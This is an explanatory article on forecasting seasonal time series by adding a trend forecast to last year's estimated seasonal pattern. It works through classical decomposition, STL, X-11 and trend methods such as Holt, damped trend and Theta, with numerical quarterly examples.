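# Forecasting a seasonal series by adding a trend forecast to last year's seasonal pattern

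## How the method works, with a small example

A decomposition forecast of a seasonal time series is the sum of two forecasts, one of the trend and one of the seasonal pattern. The trend is the slowly moving level of the series, and the seasonal pattern is the amount by which each month or quarter usually sits above or below that level. The forecaster estimates both from past data and projects them separately. Projecting the trend takes a model, but forecasters usually copy the seasonal pattern from the last year of estimates. According to OTexts' *Forecasting with decomposition*, part of an online textbook, some companies use an automatic version of the method for all their operational forecasts.

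A time series is a sequence of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as monthly sales or weekly benefit claims. Many such series rise and fall with the calendar. The US Census Bureau's *X-13ARIMA-SEATS Seasonal Adjustment Program*, a guide to its software for removing these effects, mentions that car output drops in July while factories retool for new models, and that heating oil production rises each September ahead of winter. A forecaster working in May has to allow for the July drop in car output, and readers of the July figure have to avoid mistaking the drop for a slump.

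### The parts of a series

A series is usually split into trend, seasonal and irregular parts. The trend is the level that remains once the other two are removed. The Census Bureau calls it the trend-cycle, because it includes the longer swings of the economy as well as steady growth. Forecasters once tried to model the business cycle as a fourth part, but its turning points are very hard to predict, and many methods now leave the cycle in the trend, according to *Time series decomposition*, a chapter of another online textbook.

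The seasonal component is the part that repeats each cycle with roughly the same timing, direction and size. Its causes include weather, school terms and fixed holidays like Christmas. The irregular component is whatever is left over, such as the effects of strikes, natural disasters, sampling error and freak weather. Weather can affect both components. The usual winter fall in house building in the northeastern United States is seasonal, and the extra fall in an abnormally harsh January is irregular.

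The seasonal period, m, is the number of observations in one cycle, so a yearly pattern has m = 4 in quarterly data and m = 12 in monthly data. The cycle can be shorter than a year. Nau's (2014) Duke University lecture notes, *Forecasting with adjustments for inflation and seasonality*, list day-of-week patterns with a period of 5, 6 or 7 and end-of-quarter effects with a period of 3 months. A business cycle has no fixed length, so it has no m and is not seasonal.

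Write the observed value at time t as $y_t$, the trend as $\mu_t$, the seasonal component as $S_t$ and the irregular part as $I_t$. In the additive form the parts sum to the observation:

$$y_t = \mu_t + S_t + I_t$$

In the multiplicative form they multiply:

$$y_t = \mu_t \times S_t \times I_t$$

The additive form treats a seasonal effect as a fixed amount, and the multiplicative form treats it as a percentage of the level. Suppose the first quarter runs about 10 units above a trend of 122. If the trend rises to 200, an additive model still adds 10 units and forecasts 210, while a multiplicative model multiplies the trend by about 1.08 and forecasts about 216. OTexts' *Time series components* recommends the additive form when the seasonal swings stay the same size as the level changes, and the multiplicative form when they grow in proportion to it, as they commonly do in economic data. The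 choice matters less over a short history with little trend and modest seasonal swings, where Nau observes that the two forms give very similar results. A forecaster can also use the additive method on multiplicative data by taking logarithms, which turn a product into a sum, and converting the forecast back at the end.

Removing the seasonal component leaves the seasonally adjusted series, which is the form in which most economic figures are published. The Census Bureau gives examples of both additive and multiplicative adjustment. A January value of 90,000 with an additive seasonal effect of −10,000 has an adjusted value of 90,000 − (−10,000), or 100,000. A January value of 100,000 with a multiplicative factor of 0.80 has an adjusted value of 100,000/0.80, or 125,000. The adjusted series still contains the irregular component, so it is less smooth than the trend, and a one-month dip in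 it may not reflect a change in the trend.

### The forecast equation

The forecast origin, T, is the last date whose data the forecaster uses. The horizon, h, is the number of periods ahead. In the additive case the forecast for date T+h is

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = \hat{\mu}_{T+h} + \hat{S}_{T+h-m\lceil h/m \rceil}$$

where a hat marks an estimate or a forecast, and $\lceil h/m \rceil$ means h divided by m, rounded up to a whole number. In the multiplicative case the plus sign becomes a multiplication sign.

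The first term is the trend forecast. The second is the seasonal estimate for the same season in the last estimated cycle, which the subscript identifies. For horizons up to one full cycle, h/m rounds up to 1, so the subscript points m periods before the target date. In the second cycle, h/m rounds up to 2, so it points two cycles back. This date always falls within the last m observations, so every future January receives the estimate for the most recent January in the data.

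The code in statsmodels, a Python statistics library, does the same thing by repeating the last m values of the estimated seasonal component until they cover the horizon, then adding them to the forecast of the seasonally adjusted series. In its documentation, the subscript is T−k, with $k = m - h + m\lfloor (h-1)/m \rfloor$ (the half-brackets here mean rounding down), which gives the same date.

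The equation has no term for the irregular part. Its size and timing are unpredictable by definition, so the best guess for it is zero (or one if the parts are multiplied).

In a common variation, forecasters never isolate the trend. They follow three steps that Nau gives: seasonally adjust the data, forecast the adjusted series with a nonseasonal model, and put the seasonal effects back. Both methods use the same seasonal term, but they treat the latest irregular movement differently. Say the last observation is 129, made up of a trend of 120, a seasonal effect of +6 and an irregular +3. The adjusted value is then 123. A forecaster who repeats that value carries the irregular 3 into the forecast for every future quarter, whereas one who extends the trend estimate starts from 120 and drops it. Better nonseasonal models start somewhere between 120 and 123.

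### A quarterly example

Suppose a company's quarterly sales data end in a fourth quarter, when the trend stands at 120 and is rising by 2 a quarter. The estimated seasonal effects for the last year are +10 in the first quarter, −4 in the second, −12 in the third and +6 in the fourth. They sum to zero, as additive effects should over a full year. Without that convention, the split between trend and seasonal effects would be arbitrary, because adding 5 to every seasonal effect and subtracting 5 from the trend would still reproduce the data exactly.

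The table applies the equation. Its last column holds a rival forecast, which the next paragraphs explain.

| Quarters ahead (h) | Season | Trend forecast | Seasonal estimate | Decomposition forecast | Seasonal naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q1 | 122 | +10 | 132 | 124 |
| 2 | Q2 | 124 | −4 | 120 | 112 |
| 3 | Q3 | 126 | −12 | 114 | 106 |
| 4 | Q4 | 128 | +6 | 134 | 126 |
| 5 | Q1 | 130 | +10 | 140 | 124 |

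In the fifth row, h = 5 and m = 4, so h/m = 1.25 rounds up to 2 and the subscript is T + 5 − 8 = T − 3. That is the first quarter of the last year in the data, the same quarter that supplied the +10 for h = 1. The forecast rises from 132 at h = 1 to 140 at h = 5 only because the trend rises by 8.

Forecasters use the seasonal naive forecast, the simplest alternative, as a benchmark. It repeats the last observed value from the same season. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple methods, gives the examples of forecasting next January with last January's figure and next Wednesday with last Wednesday's. If the company's trend also rose by 2 a quarter last year, and nothing irregular happened, its sales that year were 124, 112, 106 and 126, and the seasonal naive forecast repeats those four numbers every year. The method reproduces the seasonal pattern but includes no trend. In the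 example, its forecast is therefore 8 below the decomposition forecast in each quarter of the first year, which is four quarters of growth, and 16 below it in the second.

The seasonal naive forecast also copies one-off events from last year. If a strike had cut third-quarter sales from 106 to 96, the seasonal naive forecast for the next third quarter would be 96. A decomposition that assigned the loss to the irregular part would keep its forecast at 114. The seasonal naive forecast is still the best possible one for a series in which each value equals the value one cycle earlier plus random noise.

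The decomposition forecast applies the seasonal naive rule to the estimated seasonal component and uses another model for the trend. OTexts justifies this by assuming that the seasonal component does not change or changes extremely slowly.

To compare forecasts one needs a measure of error, and the most common is the root mean squared error, or RMSE. The forecaster takes the error in each period (the actual value minus the forecast), squares the errors, averages the squares and takes the square root:

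$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}$$

Suppose sales over the next four quarters turn out to be 135, 118, 113 and 136. The decomposition forecast has errors of 3, −2, −1 and 2. Their squares add up to 18, the average is 4.5 and the RMSE is about 2.1. The seasonal naive forecast has errors of 11, 6, 7 and 10, and an RMSE of about 8.7. These figures are invented for a series with a steady trend, the case that most favors the decomposition forecast. RMSE is in the units of the data, and squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones. For a series whose errors grow with its level, Nau prefers a percentage measure, because otherwise the high-level years dominate the comparison.

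### Why split the series at all

The simplest reason to split the series is that each part is easier to forecast than the whole. In the example, the trend is a straight line and the seasonal component is four numbers, while the raw series jumps from 106 to 126 in one quarter. After removing the seasonal component, the forecaster can use any of the many methods that don't model seasonality.

The other reason is that a person can examine and question each part. Someone who sees the trend on its own may decide that growth of 2 a quarter cannot last. Outliers that are hard to see in the raw data stand out in the irregular part. Errors are also easier to diagnose. If next year's sales fall short of the forecast by similar amounts in all four quarters, the trend forecast is probably wrong. If sales fall short in the first quarter and exceed the forecast in the third, while the year's total is about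 right, the seasonal estimates are probably wrong.

Splitting the series also changes how one reads a new figure. The company's seasonal effect rises by 18 from the third quarter to the fourth, from −12 to +6. So if sales rise by 15 between those quarters, seasonally adjusted sales have fallen by 3. The Census Bureau says that raw and adjusted figures often move in opposite directions like this.

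The trend and the seasonal effect can't be observed directly. A company knows that it sold 126 units, but the split into a trend of 120 and a seasonal effect of 6 is an estimate. The two estimates also depend on each other, because the seasonal effects are hard to measure while the trend is moving, and the trend is hard to measure until the seasonal effects are removed. The history of the subject consists mostly of ways to get around this circularity.

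### Where the method came from

In the survey *Forecasting* (2020), Alexander Dokumentov dates the first separation of trend and seasonality to the Dutch meteorologist Buys Ballot in 1847. Continuous work on the problem began later with the American economist Warren Persons, whose 1919 method for isolating the parts led to what Bell and Hillmer (1984), in *Issues Involved with the Seasonal Adjustment of Economic Time Series*, call an explosion of interest. Statisticians of the 1920s and early 1930s concluded that no simple formula could describe a trend over its whole length, so they turned to moving averages. Frederick Macaulay's 1931 version, which divides each observation by a one-year moving average, became the classical method. The arithmetic was laborious until 1954, when Julius Shiskin programmed a refinement of the method on the Census Bureau's first computer. Its best-known descendant,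 X-11, followed in 1965. According to Kallek (1978), in *An Overview of the Objectives and Framework of Seasonal Adjustment*, users had adjusted more than 100,000 series with X-11, probably over a hundred times as many as clerks had adjusted by hand. The bureau's current program, X-13ARIMA-SEATS, still offers the X-11 procedure. In 1990 Robert Cleveland and colleagues published STL, which replaces the moving averages with repeated local smoothing. Forecasting software such as statsmodels builds on this decomposition.

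Nearly all of this work aimed to describe the past, and the people who did it knew that seasonal patterns change. Bell and Hillmer trace the observation back to 1852, when Gilbart found a changing seasonal pattern in the circulation of bank notes. Persons wrote that seasonal variation is not exactly the same every year but used fixed factors anyway. Bell and Hillmer think this was probably because he had no convenient way to let them vary. A forecaster who copies last year's pattern makes the same compromise. If the company's first-quarter effect next year turns out to be +7, the forecast of 132 is 3 too high even with a perfect trend forecast, and the error can grow as the estimate gets older. The first thing to settle about the method is therefore how far a forecaster can trust last year's pattern.

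The second is whether to split the series at all. Moving-average adjustment developed when there were no good statistical models of seasonal series. Such models came into wide use after George Box and Gwilym Jenkins published their time series book in 1970, and a forecaster can now fit one model to the observed data, seasons included, and forecast from it directly. Bell and Hillmer, who were writing more about published statistics than about forecasting, doubted that adjustment had any general benefit once this was possible. Forecasters can test this by checking whether a single model's forecast has a smaller error than the sum of the trend forecast and the seasonal pattern, on the same series and from the same origin.

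## Estimating the trend and the seasonal component

The forecast equation requires an estimate of the trend near the forecast origin and one seasonal estimate for each season of the last cycle. Classical decomposition is the simplest way to get these estimates, and a person can do it by hand and see where it goes wrong. Most software and most statistical agencies now use STL or X-11, which start from the same idea and correct some of its faults.

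### Classical decomposition

The additive version begins with a moving average that covers exactly one cycle. Any four consecutive quarters contain each season once, so seasonal effects that sum to zero cancel in the average and the trend is left. There is one snag when m is even. An average of four quarters has its center between the second and third, which is not a date in the data. The forecaster therefore takes two neighboring four-quarter averages and averages those. The result is a 2×4 moving average:

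$$\hat{\mu}_t = \tfrac{1}{8}y_{t-2} + \tfrac{1}{4}y_{t-1} + \tfrac{1}{4}y_t + \tfrac{1}{4}y_{t+1} + \tfrac{1}{8}y_{t+2}$$

In a 2×4 average of quarterly data, the two outer values come from the same season and each get half weight, so every season still counts for a quarter of the total. Monthly data need a 2×12 average, which spans 13 months. When the seasonal period m is odd, as with daily data and a weekly pattern, a plain average of m values is already centered on a date. All of these averages leave a straight-line trend unchanged, because values equally far before and after the middle one differ from it by equal and opposite amounts.

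Next the forecaster subtracts the trend estimate from the data, leaving the seasonal effect plus the irregular part. To separate these, the forecaster averages the remaining values season by season, all the first quarters together, then the second quarters, and so on, in the hope that the irregular movements cancel. Finally, if the m averages do not sum to zero, the forecaster normalizes them by subtracting their mean from each.

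The result is one set of m seasonal values for the whole history. *Classical decomposition*, a textbook chapter, states that this method assumes the seasonal component is constant from year to year. The multiplicative version divides the series by the trend instead of subtracting it, as the additive version does, and scales the seasonal factors to average one.

### What one unusual quarter does to the estimates

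Suppose the company from the quarterly example has a three-year history in which the trend rises by 2 a quarter, from 98 to 120, and the seasonal effects are always +10, −4, −12 and +6. With no irregular movements, classical decomposition recovers all of these numbers exactly. A single large order from one customer could then add 8 to the fifth quarter, which is the first quarter of the second year.

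| Quarter | Season | Sales | True trend | Estimated trend | Sales minus estimated trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q1 | 108 | 98 | | |
| 2 | Q2 | 96 | 100 | | |
| 3 | Q3 | 90 | 102 | 103 | −13 |
| 4 | Q4 | 110 | 104 | 106 | 4 |
| 5 | Q1 | 124 | 106 | 108 | 16 |
| 6 | Q2 | 104 | 108 | 110 | −6 |
| 7 | Q3 | 98 | 110 | 111 | −13 |
| 8 | Q4 | 118 | 112 | 112 | 6 |
| 9 | Q1 | 124 | 114 | 114 | 10 |
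| 10 | Q2 | 112 | 116 | 116 | −4 |
| 11 | Q3 | 106 | 118 | | |
| 12 | Q4 | 126 | 120 | | |

The order raises the trend estimate in the five quarters whose moving average includes it, by 2 where its weight is 1/4 and by 1 where its weight is 1/8. The two first-quarter values in the last column are 16 and 10, which average 13. The other seasons average −5, −13 and 5. These four averages sum to zero, so normalizing does not change them. The estimates differ from the true effects by +3, −1, −1 and −1.

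These errors carry over into the forecast. Even with a perfect trend forecast, the forecast for next year's first quarter is 122 + 13 = 135 when it should be 132. The following year's is 143 when it should be 140, and every later first-quarter forecast is also 3 too high because the equation reuses the same seasonal estimate. Forecasts for the other quarters are 1 too low. These errors alone give an RMSE of about 1.7 over a year, and they all come from one order that arrived two years before the forecast origin.

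Extending the seasonally adjusted series gives a slightly different error. The last adjusted value is 126 − 5 = 121, which is 1 above the true trend. Adding 2 a quarter and putting the seasonal effects back gives forecasts of 136, 120, 114 and 134. The first is 4 too high, which is half the size of the order, and the other three are exactly right.

Classical decomposition also misplaces the shock in the history. It assigns only 3 of the 8 units to the irregular part, with 2 going to the trend and 3 to the seasonal effect. It also gives the first quarter of the third year, when nothing happened, an irregular value of −3, so anyone looking for the odd quarter in the irregular part would find two candidates of the same size.

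With n estimates per season, the first-quarter error is 6/n. Using ten years of data instead of three would raise n from two to nine and cut the error from 3 to about 0.7, but it would also average in much older patterns. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Time Series Analysis* accepts three years only for a crude adjustment of a series with strong, stable seasonality, and prefers at least seven.

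The effect of a shock also depends on when it occurs. If the large order had come in the twelfth quarter, it would have changed only one trend value, raising the estimate for quarter 10 from 116 to 117. The second-quarter average would become −4.5 and the four averages would sum to −0.5. Normalizing would add 0.125 to each, so no seasonal estimate would be off by more than 0.4. The harm is in the trend, because the forecast starts from its last estimate, which would be 1 too high.

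### STL

STL stands for seasonal-trend decomposition using loess. Loess, or local regression, draws a smooth curve by fitting a separate regression line around each point, giving the nearest observations the most weight. A common rule gives an observation a weight of $(1-u^3)^3$, where u is its distance from the point as a fraction of the distance at which weights reach zero. An observation halfway to that distance has a weight of about 0.67.

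The procedure has an inner loop, which alternates between the seasonal component and the trend, and an outer loop, which deals with outliers. *Correlation recurrent units* (2022), a paper on neural networks for time series, lists six steps for one pass of the inner loop:

1. Subtract the current trend estimate from the data. On the first pass the trend estimate is zero.
2. Collect the values for each season (all the Januaries, say) and smooth them across the years with loess. Extend each smoothed line by one year at both ends.
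3. Run moving averages over the combined result, then loess, to pick out any slow movement still in it.
4. Subtract that slow movement. What is left is the new seasonal component.
5. Subtract the seasonal component from the original data.
6. Smooth the outcome with loess to get the new trend.

The method fails without steps 3 and 4. On the first pass the trend has not yet been removed, so the smoothed Januaries, Februaries and so on still contain it. Subtracting the slow part removes the trend and makes the seasonal effects average roughly zero over each cycle, as normalizing does in the classical method. Step 2 adds a year at each end because the moving averages shorten the series. Their lengths are m, m and 3, so with quarterly data they use up 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 values, which is the two added years.

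After the inner loop, the outer loop computes the irregular part R and gives each observation a robustness weight:

$$\rho_t = \left(1 - \left(\frac{|R_t|}{6 \times \text{median}|R|}\right)^2\right)^2$$

The weight is zero when $|R_t|$ is at least six times the median. If the median is 0.5, an irregular value of 1.5 gets a weight of 0.56, and a value of 3 or more gets a weight of zero. The inner loop then runs again, using these weights in the two loess steps that smooth the seasonal values and the trend. *Research on Metro Transportation Flow Prediction Based on the STL-GRU Combined Model* (2025) describes this procedure for passenger counts.

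Downweighting depends on the first pass leaving the shock in the irregular part, and the company's example shows how this can fail. The irregular values from the classical decomposition have a median size of 1, so the rule would give a weight of 0.56 to both the quarter with the large order and the ordinary first quarter a year later. The rule can't separate them because the season has only two estimates, 16 and 10, which are equally far from their average. STL does somewhat better because it produces estimates for all twelve quarters, which gives three first quarters to compare. Still, three is few, and a flexible smooth can bend toward the outlier and hide it.

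The forecasting example in statsmodels' Python guide, *Seasonal-Trend decomposition using LOESS (STL)*, does not use the robust option. The guide also compares STL with and without the option on European production of electrical equipment. The results differ little, with the largest gap during the 2008 financial crisis.

The seasonal window, the number of same-season values in each local fit, is the setting that matters most for forecasting. With monthly data and a window of 7, the estimate for a given January uses seven Januaries. A short window lets the pattern change from year to year but also lets in more noise, while a long one holds the pattern steady. According to the textbook chapter *STL decomposition*, an infinite window makes the seasonal component identical in every year, as classical decomposition assumes. In the statistical language R, the function has no default window, so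 users have to choose one. The Python default is 7, which the guide advises changing in most applications. The right length depends on how quickly the true pattern changes and has to be calculated separately.

*OnlineSTL* (Mishra, Sriharsha and Zhong, 2021) calls STL the most popular decomposition technique, but lists among its weaknesses that it copes poorly with shifts in the seasonal pattern, very long cycles and high noise. The paper is concerned with computer monitoring, where a cycle can run to thousands of observations. Monthly and quarterly business data rarely have such long cycles, but they can have shifting seasonal patterns and high noise.

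### X-11's seasonal averages

Like STL, X-11 alternates between estimating the trend and the seasonal component, but it uses fixed moving averages instead of loess. It first estimates a rough trend with the classical 2×12 or 2×4 average and removes that trend from the series. Then it averages each season's values over neighboring years to estimate the seasonal effects, subtracts them from the original series, and estimates a better trend from the adjusted series. It uses that trend to estimate the seasonal effects again. The second trend comes from a Henderson average, a moving average whose weights the actuary Robert Henderson derived in 1916 to give a smooth curve that can still follow a turning point. The program runs through the whole sequence three times, correcting for extreme values as it goes.

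X-11 differs from the classical method in using moving seasonal averages. A 3×3 average is the average of three successive three-year averages, which gives weights of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9 to five consecutive years. The 3×5 and 3×9 versions span seven and eleven years. Because the average moves along the series, the seasonal component can change over time. In a quarterly example in the IMF's *Seasonal Adjustment and Estimation of Trend-Cycles*, the first-quarter factor drifts from 0.990 in 1996 to 0.969 in 2000. A forecaster who used a single constant factor, about 0.977, for 2001 would be nearly 1 percent above the latest estimate.

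*X-11*, the documentation for the JDemetra+ adjustment software, explains that by default the program picks the length of the average from the data. It divides the average yearly change in the irregular part by the average yearly change in the seasonal part. If the ratio is below 2.5, the program uses the 3×3 average; between 3.5 and 5.5, the 3×5; and above 6.5, the 3×9, so noisier series get longer averages. If the ratio falls between these ranges, the program drops the last year and tries again, up to five times, before defaulting to the 3×5.

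X-11 weights outliers using the standard deviation of the irregular part, measured over five-year spans. A value within 1.5 standard deviations keeps its full weight, a value beyond 2.5 gets none, and the weight falls linearly in between. With a standard deviation of 2, an irregular value of 4 would get half weight. The program replaces a downweighted value with an average of itself and the nearest normal values from the same season. This handles a single unusual quarter fairly well, but the IMF warns that it generally does not handle lasting jumps in the level of the series or the effects of moving holidays, which can end up in the seasonal factors. Statisticians try to remove those effects before the averaging starts.

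### The end of the series

A centered average needs data from both sides of each point, so it cannot estimate the trend at the end of the series, where the forecaster needs it most. In the table above, the trend column is blank for the last two quarters, and a 2×12 average on monthly data stops six months before the series ends.

An average of the last full cycle is a substitute that needs no future data, but it lags the trend. An average of the latest 12 months estimates the level at the middle of those months, 5.5 months ago, so if the series grows by 2 a month, the estimate is 11 too low today. For the company, the last four quarters average (124 + 112 + 106 + 126)/4 = 117, while the trend is 120, a lag of 1.5 quarters of growth. A trend forecast that starts from 117 begins with an error as large as the one the shock caused. The lag also delays turning points. In an Australian Bureau of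 Statistics example, an off-center 12-month average shifts a 24-month cycle by 5.5 months and shrinks it to 63 percent of its true size.

A forecaster can remove the lag on a steady trend by smoothing twice. Mishra and colleagues were working with a stream of data that had no future values, so they smoothed the data, smoothed the residuals, and added the two results. Applied to the company's trailing average, the second pass adds the missing 3 and gives a trend of exactly 120. It also makes the trend more sensitive to the newest figure, whose weight rises from 1/4 to 7/16. An irregular 3 in the latest quarter would then move the trend estimate by 1.3 instead of 0.75.

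The same trade-off arises in official programs. For the last point of a series, X-11 uses one-sided Henderson weights. In the middle of a series, the 13-month Henderson filter uses six months on each side and gives the central month a weight of 0.240. At the end, it gives the latest month a weight of 0.421 and the month before 0.353. On a straight line these end weights lag by only about 0.4 of a month, but they react strongly to anything unusual in the latest month. The Australian Bureau of Statistics notes that they also amplify 12-month cycles, so any seasonal movement that the adjustment missed grows larger in the trend estimate for the latest month.

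The seasonal averages need one-sided versions too. For the final year, the 3×3 average puts weights of 11/27 on that year, 11/27 on the year before and 5/27 on the year before that. A decomposition forecast copies the final year's seasonal estimates. If the outlier correction misses an irregular movement of 8 in the first quarter of that year, about 3.3 of it enters the seasonal estimate before normalizing, and the forecast carries that error into next year.

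One-sided weights contain implicit forecasts, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Use of ARIMA Models for Improving Revisions of X-11 Seasonal Adjustment* (2002). In the 3×3 case, they give the same result as applying the ordinary five-year weights with both missing years filled in by the same forecast. That forecast is 2/9 of the latest year, 5/9 of the year before and 2/9 of the year before that. This is rather arbitrary, and the program would use it for every series, regardless of the data.

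The alternative is to forecast the series explicitly, attach the forecasts to the end, and apply the ordinary centered weights to the longer series. X-11-ARIMA introduced this in the 1970s using ARIMA models, which predict a series from its own past values and past errors. The current Census Bureau program adds a year of forecasts by default. When the real figures replace the forecasts, the estimates change, and this change is called a revision. If the forecasts cover every future value the average needs, the revision from a single averaging step depends only on the forecast errors. For a 3×3 average, it is 2/9 of the first year's error plus 1/9 of the second's. If both forecasts were 9 too high, the seasonal estimate would fall by 3.

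That formula suggests that bad forecasts should do harm, and that some series might be better off without any forecasts. In 1978 the statistician E. B. Dagum advised keeping average forecast errors under 5 percent for well-behaved series and under 10 percent for very irregular ones. Czaplicki's *The Effect of Forecast Quality on Seasonal Adjustment Revisions* tested this advice on monthly US construction spending series whose year-ahead forecasts missed by 20 percent or more on average. It compared the first estimate for each month with the estimate after two to five more years of data, using no forecasts, 12 months of forecasts, and enough forecasts to use centered weights throughout.

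She found no point at which the forecasts became so inaccurate that using them made revisions larger. Extending the series gave smaller revisions in all 18 comparisons, and 17 of the differences were statistically significant. Twelve months of forecasts did about as well as the full set, which was significantly better on only two of nine measures. Bobbitt and Otto had found in 1990 that a full set did better, and that a standard model reduced revisions as much as a carefully chosen one.

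One of Czaplicki's side results helps explain why. Series with larger one-month-ahead forecast errors had larger revisions, with a correlation of 0.86 when she used 12 months of forecasts and 0.81 when she used none. A series that is hard to forecast is apparently hard to adjust either way, because adjustment without explicit forecasts still relies on implicit ones. Her sample came from one survey and covered only 2000–2004, to limit the influence of the Great Recession, so the result may not hold when a slump throws every forecast off. It also concerns revisions, not the accuracy of a forecast built on the estimates, though a smaller revision does mean that the seasonal estimate a forecaster copies today is closer to the one that later data will support.

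Even with the best of these fixes, the newest estimates remain provisional. The IMF notes that one observation is usually not enough to tell an outlier from a change in trend, and that the estimated trend continues in its old direction for several periods after a turning point. Estimates from the middle of a series already use later data, so anyone testing a decomposition forecast has to redo the decomposition at each forecast origin. Forecast extension also makes the two methods less distinct. A forecaster who extends the data with a seasonal ARIMA model already has a single-model forecast for next year, and with two years of extension, a third of the weight in the last 3×3 seasonal estimate falls on that model's output.

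## Forecasting the trend on its own

After estimating the seasonal pattern, the forecaster extrapolates either the smoothed trend or the seasonally adjusted series. The choice matters most at short horizons. One quarter ahead, the trend has barely moved, so the starting level makes up almost all of the forecast.

Smoothing removes the latest irregular movement from the seasonally adjusted series, but the newest trend estimates are less stable. In Statistics NZ's *Comparing revisions in time series data*, the trend had larger revisions than the adjusted series in all 15 cases, and the difference was greater near the recent end of the series. The agency was deciding which figures to publish, but the result also matters for forecasting because forecasts start there.

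Smoothing also hides how noisy the data are. Averaging pure noise over three periods cuts the typical change from one period to the next to a third of its size, so a model fitted to the averages will produce forecast intervals that are too narrow. Nau's three steps avoid this because they leave any smoothing to the forecasting model.

### What each forecaster assumes about the slope

Write $A_t$ for the seasonally adjusted series. The simplest forecast repeats the last value, $\hat{A}_{T+h} = A_T$. This suits a random walk, a series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* distinguishes a walk whose steps average zero from one whose steps have some other average, called the drift. With drift b, the forecast is

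$$\hat{A}_{T+h} = A_T + hb, \qquad b = \frac{A_T - A_1}{T-1}$$

The drift method extends a straight line through the first and last values of the trend. It assumes growth will continue at its historical average rate, and an unusual value at either end changes the line's slope.

Simple exponential smoothing replaces the last value with a running level:

$$\ell_t = \alpha A_t + (1-\alpha)\ell_{t-1}, \qquad \hat{A}_{T+h} = \ell_T$$

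The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the forecast is the last value again, and smaller weights filter out more of the latest irregular movement. The forecast is flat, and on a growing series the level also lags behind the data. With growth of 2 a quarter and α = 0.5, the level settles 2 below the data.

Nau fitted several models to adjusted monthly US car sales from 1970 to 1993, a period of slight growth. Simple exponential smoothing with α = 0.48 had an RMSE of 1.63, compared with 1.79 for a random walk with drift. The random walk's errors tended to reverse from one month to the next, which happens when a forecast copies noise that then disappears.

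Holt's linear method, which Charles Holt developed in the 1950s, smooths the slope as well:

$$\ell_t = \alpha A_t + (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1})$$
$$b_t = \gamma(\ell_t - \ell_{t-1}) + (1-\gamma)b_{t-1}$$
$$\hat{A}_{T+h} = \ell_T + h b_T$$

This method assumes that the latest slope will continue forever. Its RMSE on the car sales was 1.72, worse than that of simple smoothing, because there was little slope.

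Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, added a damping parameter φ between 0 and 1. Their method multiplies the old slope by φ wherever it appears in Holt's two updating equations, and the forecast becomes

$$\hat{A}_{T+h} = \ell_T + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\,b_T$$

The slope fades and the forecast levels off at $\ell_T + \phi b_T/(1-\phi)$.

A non-seasonal ARIMA model has three settings: the number of past values it uses, the number of times the forecaster differences the series (replaces each value with its change from the one before), and the number of past errors. An ARIMA(1,1,1) model with a constant c is

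$$A_t - A_{t-1} = c + \phi(A_{t-1} - A_{t-2}) + e_t + \theta e_{t-1}$$

where e is the random error. If c is zero, the forecast levels off. Otherwise it ends up rising by c/(1−φ) a period. Differencing twice gives a forecast that continues the latest slope. Several of the smoothing methods are ARIMA models in another form: simple smoothing matches ARIMA(0,1,1), Holt's method ARIMA(0,2,2) and the damped trend ARIMA(1,1,2).

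The Theta method first tests the data for seasonality and, if it finds any, removes it by classical multiplicative decomposition. *The Optimised Theta Method* (Fioruci, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2015) describes the remaining steps. The forecaster fits a regression line through the adjusted series, then builds a second series by doubling each point's distance from the line, so the average of the line and the second series equals the adjusted data. The forecaster extends the line, forecasts the second series by simple exponential smoothing, averages the two forecasts and puts back any seasonal factors. Since the line rises by b per period and the smoothing forecast is flat, the average rises by b/2 per period.

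Hyndman and Billah (2001), in *Unmasking the Theta method*, showed that all this amounts to simple smoothing with drift. In the version that Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, use, the forecast is

$$\hat{A}_{T+h} = \ell_T + \frac{b}{2}\left(h - 1 + \frac{1-(1-\alpha)^T}{\alpha}\right)$$

In a long series the fraction corrects half of the smoothing lag. Theta therefore assumes that half of the historical slope will continue, a compromise that is hard to improve on. Petropoulos and Nikolopoulos, in *Optimizing Theta Model for Monthly Data*, let the weights on the two lines vary by series. On 1,428 monthly series, letting the weights range from 45 to 55 percent cut the average percentage error from 13.85 to 13.65, but a range of 30 to 70 percent raised it to 14.00.

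The table applies the formulas to the company from the quarterly example, with a level of 120 and a slope of 2. It uses φ = 0.9 for the damped trend and α = 1 for Theta.

| Forecaster | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value or simple smoothing | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Theta | 121 | 124 | 128 |
| Damped trend | 121.8 | 126.2 | 130.3 |
| Random walk with drift, or Holt | 122 | 128 | 136 |

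The forecasts differ by at most 2 over one quarter but by as much as 16 over eight quarters, almost as much as the company's largest seasonal swing.

### How the errors grow

A slope that is wrong by 0.5 a quarter makes the forecast wrong by 0.5 after one quarter, 2 after four and 4 after eight. An error in estimating a stable seasonal effect stays the same size from year to year. For example, the seasonal errors left by the one-off large order have an RMSE of about 1.7 in every year of the forecast, while the slope error gives an RMSE of about 1.4 in the first year and 3.3 in the second.

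OTexts computes a forecast interval for the seasonally adjusted series and shifts it by the seasonal estimate. It ignores uncertainty in the seasonal estimate because it is much smaller than the uncertainty in the adjusted series. This approximation is safer two years ahead than one quarter ahead, because the trend error is still small after one quarter.

Errors grow with the horizon even if the model is right, because new shocks keep arriving. SAS's *Equations for the Smoothing Models* gives the variance of Holt's forecast error h periods ahead as the one-step variance times

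$$1 + \sum_{j=1}^{h-1}(\alpha + j\alpha\gamma)^2$$

When γ = 0, the formula for the standard error of Holt's forecast is the same as for simple smoothing. With α = 0.5 for the level and γ = 0.1 for the slope, the standard error sixteen quarters ahead is 3.7 times the one-step error for Holt's method, compared with 2.2 times for simple smoothing. Holt's error grows faster because each shock changes the slope as well as the level.

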